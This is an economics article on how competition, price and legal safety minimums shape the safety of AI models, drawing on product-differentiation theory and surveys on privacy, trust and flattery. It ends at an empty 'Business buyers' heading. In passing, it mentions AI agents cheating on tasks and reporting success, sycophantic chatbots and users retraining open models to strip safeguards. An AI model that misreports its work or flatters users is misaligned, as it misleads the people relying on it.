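# Safety as a product attribute in AI markets: how competition and regulated minimums affect it

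## Safety as something buyers can choose

Artificial intelligence (AI) models differ in safety, meaning how unlikely they are to cause harm. The companies that train them decide how much to spend on testing, on teaching a model to decline dangerous requests, and on watching for misuse. Some customers care much more about safety than others when choosing a model. Economists use the term product differentiation when rival sellers offer versions of a product that buyers do not regard as identical. Governments sometimes set a legal minimum in such markets, as they do for crash protection in cars.

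This branch of economics bears on three questions about AI. The first is whether users sort themselves by how much they value safety, with cautious users buying models that stay under their developer's control and others downloading models that anyone can alter. The second is whether there is a growing segment of low-safety products, which people choose either because they have few safeguards or despite that. The third is when a legal minimum raises the average safety of the models people use and when it lowers it.

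### Developers, adapters, and closed and open models

A *developer* is a company that trains a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Serving one more customer costs very little by comparison. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded from this cost pattern that the market for the most capable models tends toward one or a few sellers, with much stiffer competition among models behind the frontier.

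Many people use a model only through the product of an *adapter*, a firm that fits a developer's model to a purpose such as legal drafting or customer service. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) describe a process in which the developer brings the model to some level of safety and performance, and the adapter may then add more. The safety of the finished product therefore depends on both firms.

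A *closed model* is one that people can reach only through a service run by its developer or a partner. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes in its definition the undisclosed procedure that turns the user's text into output text, which may involve filters and several models. With an *open-weight model*, or open model for short, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most open models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers don't release the training data and code.

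Safety depends on who has control after release. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, cut off abusive customers and repair a flaw for everyone at once, but the developer of an open model can do none of this for copies that other people run. Bengio and colleagues note that users can retrain an open model to undo its safety training, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are public. They add that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. Developers can make tampering harder by removing harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues say this resists malicious retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

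Being open and being unsafe are therefore separate properties, and people have other reasons to pick an open model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists, among other reasons, keeping sensitive data on the premises, working without a reliable internet connection, and adapting a model to a language that large developers neglect. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building is choosing a kind of safety. It doesn't have to give up much capability, either. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

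### Who bears the harm

How much a buyer will pay for safety depends heavily on whether the harm would fall on the user, the firm that deploys the model, or third parties.

Bad medical advice and leaked private data hurt the user. Anyone who understood the risk would pay something to avoid it, but the risk can be hard to see. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a user comparing the two versions might well prefer the warmer, more dangerous one.

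A firm that deploys AI suffers when its agent cheats on a task and reports success, or when its chatbot embarrasses it in front of customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency is willing to pay the developer for a safer model or to do further safety training with its own data. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer bears none of the losses from accidents directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms that pay for access. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

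Anthropic has tried to make safety a selling point. According to Fortune (2026), its safety-first positioning has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* also credits this positioning with helping the company win over big business. This is a plausible account of why firms buy, but it does not separate what they paid for safety from what they paid for a capable model.

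Third parties bear the harm when a model helps someone attack a company's network, or produces sexual images of a person who never agreed to them. They would also bear most of the harm if an AI system escaped human control. Economists call a harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller an *externality*. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 per customer, is worth $1 to that customer, and spares strangers an expected $5 of harm. Society gains $4 overall, but the developer can add at most $1 to the price, so it earns $1 less on every sale and has no commercial reason to install the safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe this pattern as a market failure, in which firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

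One incident can cause more than one kind of harm. The traveller who followed the chatbot's advice may lose the price of a ticket, while the agency loses a customer. The law also affects who bears the losses. If courts made developers pay the victims of AI-assisted attacks, developers would bear some of the cost of harm to strangers and have a financial reason to reduce it. It is unclear how far courts will do this, because developers, adapters and users share responsibility for a given harm.

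### When a safeguard displeases the customer

Many of the safeguards that protect third parties make the model refuse certain requests, such as to write malicious code or explain a poison. A refusal makes the product worse for the person who asked, whether or not their reasons were innocent.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 480 participants in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Each participant received a request and a benign or malicious motive for making it, then rated the response. Participants preferred full compliance whichever motive they had been assigned, but answers that gave general information without usable detail drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. A developer can therefore withhold dangerous details and lose less goodwill than it would with a flat refusal.

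People also react to refusals outside the laboratory. A model's output varies at random, so it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers almost the same request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation in conversation logs from 15 older models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed that a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. The study measured only whether users sent another message, not whether they switched to a different model.

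Firms that buy models disagree too about whether refusals make a model better. A school may want a tutoring chatbot to refuse sexual or violent requests, and would consider it defective if it didn't. But Kireyev points out that the same refusals drive customers away from role-play and companion apps.

### The equal-price test

Economists tell these situations apart by asking whether all consumers would choose the same product if both cost the same. In *Vertical product differentiation*, Beath and Katsoulacos (1991) call the difference *vertical* if they would, and *horizontal* if consumers would rank the products differently.

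*On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) illustrates the distinction between horizontal and vertical differentiation with two shops that sell the same good to the residents of one street. Differentiation is horizontal if both shops stand among the houses, because each resident prefers the nearer shop and which one is nearer depends on where the resident lives. It is vertical if both shops stand beyond the same end of the street, because the same shop is then closer for every resident.

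Protection against data leaks is close to purely vertical. At equal prices, nobody who types in private information wants the model that leaks more. Buyers who agree on that ranking can still differ in their *taste for safety* (θ in the formulas), which is the amount a buyer will pay for one more unit of safety. Say one model is two units safer than another and costs $5 more a month. A clinic with a θ of $10 values the extra safety at $20 and buys the safer model. A hobbyist with a θ of $1 values it at $2 and buys the cheaper one. Refusals are horizontal because buyers disagree about them even at equal prices. If a safeguard protects strangers and the customer never notices it, most buyers would probably still agree that it makes the model safer. But their θ for that kind of safety may be near zero, and then they will pay hardly any premium for it.

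Real products often fall between the two types. In *Nesting horizontal and vertical differentiation*, Gabszewicz and Wauthy (2011) call the buyers who would choose a product at equal prices its *natural market*, and let the two products' natural markets differ in size. Prices in their model are in units of what it costs a buyer to travel the length of the street. In *equilibrium*, neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. When the natural markets are equal, both products sell at a price of 1. When all buyers prefer the same product, it sells at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. Agreement among buyers makes price competition fiercer because the less popular seller has no natural market and must undercut its rival to sell anything.

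Models also differ in ways other than safety. Fradkin (2025) argues in *Demand for LLMs* that if buyers only wanted the most capable model for their money, one model would dominate at each price, but actual usage does not follow this pattern. Versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model seem to replace each other but not other companies' models. A user's switch from a closed model to an open one is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how much that user values safety.

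### Safety floors and two averages

A *safety floor* is a legal minimum level of safety, the AI version of what economists call a minimum quality standard. It can apply to developers, adapters or both. The case for a floor is strongest where the harm falls on third parties, since buyers will not pay to prevent it, but a floor can also protect users who cannot judge the risk themselves.

Whether a floor works depends partly on which models it does not cover, by law or in practice. Open models already on people's own computers are one example of this *exempt supply*. The *average safety of products sold* covers only people who buy a regulated product, while the *average safety over all users* also includes people who use an exempt model.

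A safety floor can make regulated models safer while lowering the average safety of the models people use. In an invented example, AI models score from 0 to 10 on safety, and the government sets a floor of 7 for closed models but exempts open ones. The developer of a cheap closed model with 40 customers has to raise its score from 5 to 7, which makes the model more expensive and causes it to refuse more often. Half of the customers leave for an open model that scores 2, so the average score for the 40 falls from 5 to 4.5.

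| | Before the floor | After the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Careful closed model | 40 users, safety 8 | 40 users, safety 8 |
| Cheap closed model | 40 users, safety 5 | 20 users, safety 7 |
| Exempt open model | 20 users, safety 2 | 40 users, safety 2 |
| Average safety of products sold | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Average safety over all users | 5.6 | 5.4 |

The 20 customers who stayed gained two points of safety each, while the 20 who left lost three, so average safety fell. A regulator who looked only at the regulated products would miss that loss and see a clear success. With these numbers, the floor lowers average safety if more than 16 of the 40 customers leave and raises it if fewer do.

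The result also depends on where departing users go. If the same 20 people gave up AI altogether, the average over the remaining 80 users would rise to 6.25. Some economic models assign zero quality to people who buy nothing, which would lower the average over all 100 to 5. Zero is a strange score for people who can no longer get bad advice from a model, so it matters which method a study uses.

Both averages weight every user equally, which suits harms to users better than harms to third parties. If one of the 20 people who switched wanted help with a cyberattack, that switch could do more damage than the other 19 combined.

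## How competing sellers choose different quality levels

The invented example of a safety floor treated each model's safety score as fixed. In a real market, sellers choose how safe to make their products, and each choice depends on what rivals offer. Economists have a standard explanation for vertical differences, in which sellers who could all offer the same quality choose different levels.

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) used the taste parameter θ to study a single seller with a range of products. *Price competition, quality and income disparities* (Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) worked out what two sellers would charge if their qualities were fixed and their customers had different incomes. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) then let sellers choose their quality and whether to enter the market. *Endogenous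 Quality Choice* (Motta, 1993) compared fixed costs of quality, which a seller pays once, with variable costs, which rise with the number of units sold.

### Two sellers and three groups of buyers

In a simple model of this competition, one seller offers a high level of safety, H, at price P, and the other offers a lower level, L, at price p. Each person buys one product or none. A buyer with taste θ for safety gets a net benefit of θs minus the price from a product with safety s, and zero from buying nothing. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Reaching safety s costs a seller s²/2, so doubling safety quadruples the cost. Serving additional customers costs nothing.

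The sellers choose their safety levels, see each other's choices, and then set prices. Shaked and Sutton justify this order by noting that a firm can change its price at will but has to modify its production facilities to change its product. An AI developer can likewise cut its price overnight, but retraining a model takes longer.

Two buyers mark the boundaries between groups. One gets the same net benefit from either product, so θH − P = θL − p, which gives

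θ = (P − p)/(H − L).

The other is indifferent between the low-safety product and nothing, so θL − p = 0, which gives

θ = p/L.

Buyers whose taste for safety, θ, is above the upper boundary buy the safer product, those between the two boundaries buy the less safe one, and those below the lower boundary buy nothing. They sort themselves this way even though neither seller can observe anyone's θ.

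Each seller then picks the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. A higher price brings in more from each customer but drives some away. For the high-safety seller the best balance is P = (H − L + p)/2, and for the low-safety seller it is p = PL/(2H). Both conditions hold at once only at these prices:

P = 2H(H − L)/(4H − L)

p = L(H − L)/(4H − L)

The high-safety seller then serves a share 2H/(4H − L) of all people and its rival serves H/(4H − L), exactly half as many.

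### Why the sellers move apart

Both price formulas contain H − L as a factor, so both prices fall to zero if the products are equally safe. Buyers would then choose on price alone, and either seller could take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. They would undercut each other until the price reached the cost of serving one more customer, which is zero here, and neither would recover what it had spent on safety.

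Alvisi (2000), in *Quality Choice, Fixed Costs and Equilibrium in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, calculated the outcome for a cost of s²/2. Each seller raises its safety until a little more would add as much to its costs as to its revenue:

4H(4H² − 3HL + 2L²)/(4H − L)³ = H

H²(4H − 7L)/(4H − L)³ = L

The solution is H = 0.2533 and L = 0.0482. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio means that one product is about five times as safe as the other. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives the rest of the table.

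| | High-safety seller | Low-safety seller |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.2533 | 0.0482 |
| Price | 0.108 | 0.010 |
| Customers' taste for safety (θ) | above 0.475 | 0.213 to 0.475 |
| Share of all people | 52.5% | 26.2% |
| Revenue | 0.0565 | 0.0027 |
| Cost of safety | 0.0321 | 0.0012 |
| Profit | 0.0244 | 0.0015 |

The remaining 21.3% of people buy nothing. People who buy the less safe product are choosing sensibly given their tastes. A buyer with a θ of 0.3 gets a net benefit of 0.004 from it and would lose 0.032 by paying for the safer one. Alvisi notes that the model works equally well if people differ in income, in which case the low-safety seller's customers are poorer rather than careless.

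The low-safety seller earns one-sixteenth of its rival's profit, but staying low is still its most profitable choice. If it raised its safety to 0.10 while its rival's level stayed the same, it would make a small loss, and at 0.15 it would lose 0.006. Matching its rival exactly would cost it 0.032 and bring in no revenue. If it chose a level above its rival's, it would lose at least about 0.025.

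The expense of safety only partly explains why sellers choose different levels of it. Wauthy (1996), in *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, studied sellers who can choose any quality up to a ceiling for free. One seller chooses the ceiling. When tastes are as widely spread as they are here, the other chooses four-sevenths of it, because with higher quality it would lose more revenue from a lower price than it would gain from extra customers. For safety, this means that cheaper safety research would narrow the gap between sellers without closing it. The less safe product would rise from 19% to 57% of the leader's level, and its seller would still leave out safeguards that cost it nothing.

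Motta found that sellers also choose different quality levels when they compete in quantities, where each firm decides how much to sell and the market sets the price. The gap in quality was smaller than under price competition. This might matter for AI if a shortage of computing power limits how many customers each developer can serve, since a developer with no spare capacity gains little by undercutting its rivals.

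A monopolist with the same costs as the two sellers would choose a safety level of 0.25, charge 0.125 and serve half of all people. With two sellers, the safer product is about as safe as the monopolist's but has a lower price, and a much less safe product brings in a second group of customers. Competition therefore lowers the average safety of products sold from 0.25 to 0.185. If people who buy nothing are counted as zero, however, the average rises from 0.125 to 0.146.

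Both sellers provide too little safety even by the standards of their own customers. Alvisi considered a planner who sets the two quality levels, leaves prices to the sellers and doesn't let either of them lose money. To maximise the combined benefit to buyers and sellers, the planner would choose about 0.379 and 0.104. That calculation leaves out third parties, so the right levels would be higher where they bear some of the harm.

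### When low quality is squeezed out

The low-safety seller survives partly because some people care very little about safety. If everyone cares at least somewhat, competition can eliminate it.

In Wauthy's analysis, the low-quality seller's choice depends on the ratio of the highest θ to the lowest. If the ratio is above about 8.7, that seller chooses four-sevenths of the top quality. At a ratio of 4 it chooses 40%, and at 3 it chooses 25%. The quality gap is wider when buyers are more alike because a small price cut can easily lure similar buyers away, so the sellers need a bigger difference in quality to avoid a price war.

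If the most cautious buyers value safety at no more than twice what the least cautious buyers do, the low-quality seller gets no customers. Suppose one model is a unit safer than the other, and the amounts buyers would pay for that unit are spread evenly between $10 and $18 a month. The safer model's developer can charge just under $10, and even the least cautious buyer will choose it if the other model is free. The developer has no reason to charge more, because at $11 it would lose an eighth of its customers and its revenue would fall from about $10 to about $9.60 per person in the market.

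Shaked and Sutton found a similar limit when buyers differ in income. If the richest buyer earns less than four times as much as the poorest, at most two products can attract customers. Competition between the best products makes them so cheap that even the poorest buyer wouldn't take a third, worse product for free. If a third firm enters anyway, all three move to the top quality and their prices fall to zero. A firm that foresees this will stay out if entering costs anything.

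*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) sets out the general conditions under which price competition limits the number of firms in an industry. In *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure*, Shaked and Sutton (1987) argue that such an industry must stay concentrated however large the economy grows. This goes further than Vipra and Korinek's point about the high cost of training a leading AI model, because a high fixed cost leaves room for more firms as the market grows, while a limit that comes from price competition does not.

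Constantatos and Perrakis (1995), in *Différenciation verticale et structure du marché*, give a test for whether the limit applies. It resembles the equal-price test, but each product is priced at its average cost, excluding the fixed cost of entering the market. If all consumers would then choose the same product, only a limited number of firms can survive, even when entry costs almost nothing.

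With some AI safeguards, every user would probably choose the safer model if both versions were sold at cost. Once a developer has trained a model not to reveal private data, for example, it may cost no more to run than the original. Screening each request with a second model, however, adds to the cost of every answer, so users who don't care about the protection would choose a cheaper service without it.

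Whether a low-quality seller can survive also depends on how widely buyers' tastes vary. Nearly every user wants some protection from data leaks, so a seller with poor privacy could be squeezed out if users could recognise the problem. But many buyers have a θ close to zero for safeguards that protect strangers, and the safer seller cannot afford a price cut large enough to win them over. Alvisi notes that when some people still buy nothing, another firm can always enter with a very low quality and make a profit before entry costs. The natural limit on the number of firms therefore offers little protection to third parties.

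### When low quality takes the lead

In the two-seller model, the safer product always has more customers and earns more profit, but many real markets look different. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, mentions that organic food had about 2% of the German food market at the time. Kuhn attributes the difference to the standard model's assumption that a product with no quality is worth nothing. A low-quality product can still be useful, as a car with poor brakes is for getting to work.

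Kuhn adds a baseline benefit that every buyer gets from the product regardless of its quality. When quality means safety, the baseline is the value of everything else the product does. Kuhn also assumes that each unit sold costs the seller more when its quality is higher.

Suppose an AI model is worth $9 a month to every customer, apart from its safety. Each unit of safety costs the seller $10 per customer. A working model needs at least one unit, and no seller can provide more than two. Customers' taste for safety is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Under Kuhn's formulas, one seller chooses two units of safety and the other chooses one for every maximum in the table.

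| Highest taste for safety | Customers per 100 people: safer product | Customers per 100 people: less safe product | Profit per 100 people: safer product | Profit per 100 people: less safe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 42 | 36 | $539 | $196 |
| $20 | 35 | 40 | $245 | $160 |
| $15 | 28 | 44 | $114 | $144 |

As people's taste for safety falls relative to the baseline, the low-safety seller first attracts more customers than its high-safety rival and later earns more profit. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) reports the same sequence, which also affects whether a legal minimum helps.

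A low-quality seller can lead the market only if its product costs less to supply per customer. If safety were purely a fixed cost, the high-safety seller could match any price its rival set and win every customer. Much of developers' safety spending, such as testing before release, is a fixed cost. But a safeguard that annoys customers has the same effect as a cost per customer. If refusals make a model worth $3 a month less to everyone who uses it, the developer has to charge $3 a month less to keep the same customers, and its profit falls as if it had spent that amount on each of them.

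### Which case fits AI

Most of an AI model's value comes from its capabilities, and safety is one attribute among several, so Kuhn's version is more realistic than one in which buyers pay only for safety. It may still not be realistic enough, because its formulas apply when the baseline is modest and some people buy nothing. Many current users would presumably pay for one model or another in any case, and Kuhn notes that the size of the baseline has no effect once everyone buys.

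In the same model, if everyone buys, the less safe product has more customers and more profit whenever the average buyer values a unit of safety at less than the cost of supplying it to one customer. If that cost is $10 and buyers' valuations are spread evenly from zero to $15, the average is $7.50 and the less safe product gets 56% of customers. If valuations are spread evenly from zero to $30, the average is $15 and the safer product gets 56%.

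The answer for AI therefore depends on the safeguard. Protection against data leaks could easily be worth more to the average user than it costs, so a safer product should lead on that measure. Buyers place almost no value on a safeguard that protects strangers, so if it slows the model down or leads to more refusals, the rule favours the seller that leaves it out.

These predictions assume that the two models are equally capable. If one developer leads in both capability and safety, as may happen, its sales are weak evidence of how much buyers value safety. Fradkin's usage data suggest that models also differ in ways that appeal to different people. Two developers can therefore match each other on safety with less risk, because each keeps some customers who prefer its model for other reasons. Fabra and Montero (2017) note that horizontal differences like these, if strong enough, can lead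 rivals to offer the same quality levels. The more AI models differ in other respects, the less reason there is to expect one developer to keep safety low just to avoid a price war.

### Several tiers from one seller

A single developer can also sell several versions of a product, for example by reserving its strongest data protection for an expensive business plan. Mussa and Rosen showed why such a seller would make its cheapest version worse than that version's buyers want, even when they would pay for the improvement.

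For example, a monopolist might have equal numbers of casual customers, with a θ of 2, and cautious customers, with a θ of 3. Each unit sold with safety s costs the seller s²/2. In a competitive market, casual customers would buy a safety level of 2 and cautious customers a level of 3. If the monopolist offers those two versions, it can charge 4 for the basic one. The premium version is worth 9 to a cautious customer, but that customer would get a net benefit of 2 from buying the basic version, so the monopolist can charge at most 7 for the premium one.

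The monopolist does better by lowering the basic version's safety from 2 to 1.

| | Basic version at safety 2 | Basic version at safety 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of basic version | 4 | 2 |
| Price of premium version | 7 | 8 |
| Profit per casual customer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Profit per cautious customer | 2.5 | 3.5 |

By lowering the safety of its basic version, the seller loses 0.5 on each casual customer and gains 1 on each cautious one. The premium version stays as safe as before, so the casual customers bear the whole loss of safety. The more cautious customers there are, the less safe the seller makes the basic version. Once they outnumber the casual customers by two to one, it stops offering a basic version.

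A software developer pays to create its best version and can then copy it, or remove features from it, for almost nothing. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2024), in *Screening in Digital Monopolies*, found that a monopolist with such costs should sell only its best version if each buyer's benefit equals their taste for quality multiplied by the version's quality. Suppose the best version has a safety level of 1 and a price of $0.50, and people's tastes for safety are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of them buy it, which brings in $25 per 100 people. Adding a version half as safe for $0.20 attracts ten new customers per 100 people, but ten existing customers switch to it, and revenue falls to $24.

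Selling a degraded version can be profitable if people's needs are similar at the basic level and differ more at higher levels. Dall'Ara and Sartori give the example of software that everyone uses for basic tasks and only some people use for advanced ones. Safety may partly work like this. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot that doesn't leak their password, but a hospital will pay far more than a student for detailed records of who has seen its data. A developer could then profit by withholding those records from cheaper plans, even though including them would cost nothing.

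Competition limits how far a seller can do this. Dall'Ara and Sartori also consider several firms that each develop a best version before setting prices. The firms undercut each other until any quality that at least two of them can supply is free, so only the firm with the best version can charge. More buyers get the best version than under a monopoly, but firms invest less in its quality. Open AI models are only a partial match for the free version, because the theory uses a single measure of quality and an open model can be close to the best closed ones in capability while having much weaker safeguards.

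Competing firms may also avoid offering each other's tiers. Fabra and Montero describe a 1989 result by Champsaur and Rochet in which rivals choose separate quality ranges to soften price competition, giving up the extra profit from serving every type of customer. That result assumes buyers can compare offers without effort. Fabra and Montero found that if searching takes even a very small effort, each firm can end up offering a full range of products, because buyers respond less readily to a rival's lower price. If it takes effort to compare the safety of AI models, several developers could each sell both a safer version and a cheaper one.

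## What users and firms say they will pay for

How much buyers value each safeguard affects how far they sort themselves by safety and which seller leads. Researchers can estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by watching what they choose. Most of the evidence on AI comes from asking, and most of it concerns privacy, where the harm falls on the user.

### Privacy

Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and weighted the answers to match the country's AI users. Each person made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans and could reject both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the provider trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.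 Each choice concerned a kind of task for which that person already used AI.

Prices and features varied independently, so Zou could estimate how much each affected people's choices. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of a $1 price change gives the feature's value in dollars.

| Feature | Value per month | Effect on the chance that people choose the plan | Main reason for choice |
|---|---|---|---|
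| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 percentage points | 29% of choices |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |
| Price | | −1 point per extra $1 | 38% |

People would pay nearly four times as much to keep human reviewers out of their conversations as to keep the conversations out of training data. Zou points out that public debate focuses mostly on training. A developer that wants to sell privacy may gain more from a promise about who can read conversations than from one about training.

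The values also depend on the task. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 a month for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed. The same person can therefore value safety more when asking about a rash than when asking for a recipe, and could switch between safer and less safe models within a day. About 43% of the users in the survey already send different tasks to different assistants.

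People also differ in how much they would pay. Among those most worried about how companies use their data, avoiding human review was worth more than $15 and keeping their data out of training almost $7. But these group averages don't show how many people would pay almost nothing, and that number determines whether a seller with poor privacy can survive.

The ranking of the three features is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Zou estimates that about 61% of people would choose a plan without human review over an otherwise identical plan with it at the same price. By the equal-price test, nearly everyone should, so many answers probably reflected indifference or inattention. Adding $10 to a plan's price reduced the share of people choosing it by only about 10 percentage points, perhaps because nobody had to pay. If real buyers were twice as sensitive to price and cared just as much about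 privacy, every dollar value in the table would halve, and avoiding human review would be worth $5.60. Zou advises reading the figures as relative values, not as market prices.

People's past behavior suggests lower values. More than 80% of the users said they worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Some of the rest may rely on free controls such as temporary chats, and many don't know what their assistant does with their data. Zou also cites a 2017 experiment by Athey, Catalini and Tucker, in which small incentives and inconveniences had more influence than people's stated preferences on whether they protected their personal data.

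Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults what they would pay for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people. Each person considered nine tasks, such as booking travel or managing money. The median answer was $5 a month to automate a task, and 30.5% of answers were zero. If $5 is typical for a whole service, the $11.20 for one privacy feature in Zou's study looks high, although Zou's plans covered everything a person does with an assistant and Wheeler's questions covered one task at a time. Some answers were plainly not realistic budgets, including an offer of $200,000 to automate a single task.

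People who worried more about privacy were about as likely as others to offer some payment for an agent. Among those who would make a one-time payment, each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with an offer about 8% higher. For monthly payments, this link was too weak to distinguish from chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Privacy worries don't seem to keep people from buying agents. The survey didn't offer a more private version of each agent, so we can't tell from it what people worried about privacy would have paid for one.

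A smaller experiment did present privacy as a feature of the product. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people an imaginary smart fridge and an imaginary voice assistant, with labels that rated their data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Participants accepted larger price increases for larger improvements in the rating. However, Pfeuffer asked how much more they would pay for the better-rated product, which encourages people to give a number above zero. The result is good evidence that people understood the labels, but weaker evidence of what they would spend.

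Privacy for the user can also conflict with safety for others. A developer investigating misuse may need people to read suspicious conversations. A plan that ruled out all human review would give the customer more privacy but might leave the customer's potential victims less safe.

### Trust in particular developers

Zou also asked people to rank AI assistants by how much they trusted them. Anthropic's Claude ranked above OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Microsoft's Copilot ranked last of the four.

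| Comparison | People who ranked both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 592 | 59% ranked Claude higher |
| Claude and Gemini | 535 | 66% ranked Claude higher |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 1,081 | 60% ranked ChatGPT higher |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 556 | 61% ranked ChatGPT higher |
| Gemini and Copilot | 574 | 57% ranked Gemini higher |

This fits Anthropic's attempt to make safety a selling point, but the company's reputation is weaker among people who don't use Claude. Of those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% of non-users and about 78% of users. Claude's users trust it about as much as ChatGPT's users trust ChatGPT, so Claude's wider gap comes from lower trust among non-users.

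Zou describes trust in Claude as a result of using it. But people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. If Zou's explanation is right, a developer that invests in safety may wait a long time to benefit, because customers have to try its product before they trust it.

Claude ranks well on trust, but only 7% of users rely on it as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. The ranking also doesn't show why people trust a company. They may be thinking of privacy, accuracy or a pleasant tone, and probably not of whether the model would help someone else commit a crime.

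### Flattery

A low-safety segment would be more likely to grow if people preferred some unsafe behaviour for its own sake. One candidate is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and support whatever they already think. Sycophancy harms the users themselves if it leads them to make worse decisions.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how AI flattery affects decisions and whether there is demand for it. They gave 1,510 people in the United States ten tasks each from a set of 30. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the person's own values, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Most tasks involved real money.

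People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to one of two chatbots for up to four minutes before deciding. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

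After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these answers for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, so each answer had a small chance of taking effect. Participants didn't know how the chatbots differed.

People chose to keep the same chatbot 65% of the time. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, a difference that could be due to chance. People also rated that version slightly less useful and enjoyable. The age of the underlying model mattered more, since people kept the older GPT-4o 5.6 percentage points less often than GPT-5.2.

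The extra flattery did affect decisions. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made final choices about one standard deviation apart (a common measure of how spread out answers are). The ordinary chatbot, although also sycophantic, narrowed that gap by about a fifth and made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra flattery cancelled most of the effect of the advice.

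Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that user demand isn't pushing companies toward more sycophancy. They also tested 102 other models, all less sycophantic than the more flattering version in the experiment. But their results also give companies little reason to reduce sycophancy. Users barely reacted to a change that removed much of the advice's value, so a developer that made its chatbot this much more flattering would lose few customers. The experiment didn't include a chatbot blunter than the ordinary one, so it can't show whether people would pay for less flattery than they get now. The average effect was small, but a minority of users could still want more flattery.

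*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found more demand for flattery. The researchers further trained a small open model from Meta on people's ratings of AI answers. One version learned from everybody's ratings together, while another also adapted to each person. The researchers then invited 530 of the raters to talk to these two versions, the original model and one that was given a written description of the user, without telling them which was which.

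In hypothetical bids between $0 and $10, participants said they would pay $0.33 a week more for the model trained on everyone's ratings than for the original, and $0.43 more for the one that adapted to each of them. The extra training also made the models half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale.

Flattery can explain only part of the premium, because the newly trained models also gave longer and more specific answers. Kirk and colleagues estimated that, with length and other traits held constant, one extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, and one extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. A half-point increase in sycophancy would therefore account for about one point of the trained models' four-to-six-point lead.

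The two experiments' results may differ because the participants were doing different things. Kirk's participants talked about their values, controversial subjects or their feelings, and no decision followed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a task to complete, often with money at stake, and a chatbot that only agreed with them was less useful. The ordinary chatbot in that experiment may also have been close to the level of flattery people like best, while Meta's original model may have been below it. If users differ in the level they prefer, flattery is a horizontal difference, like refusals.

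### Business buyers

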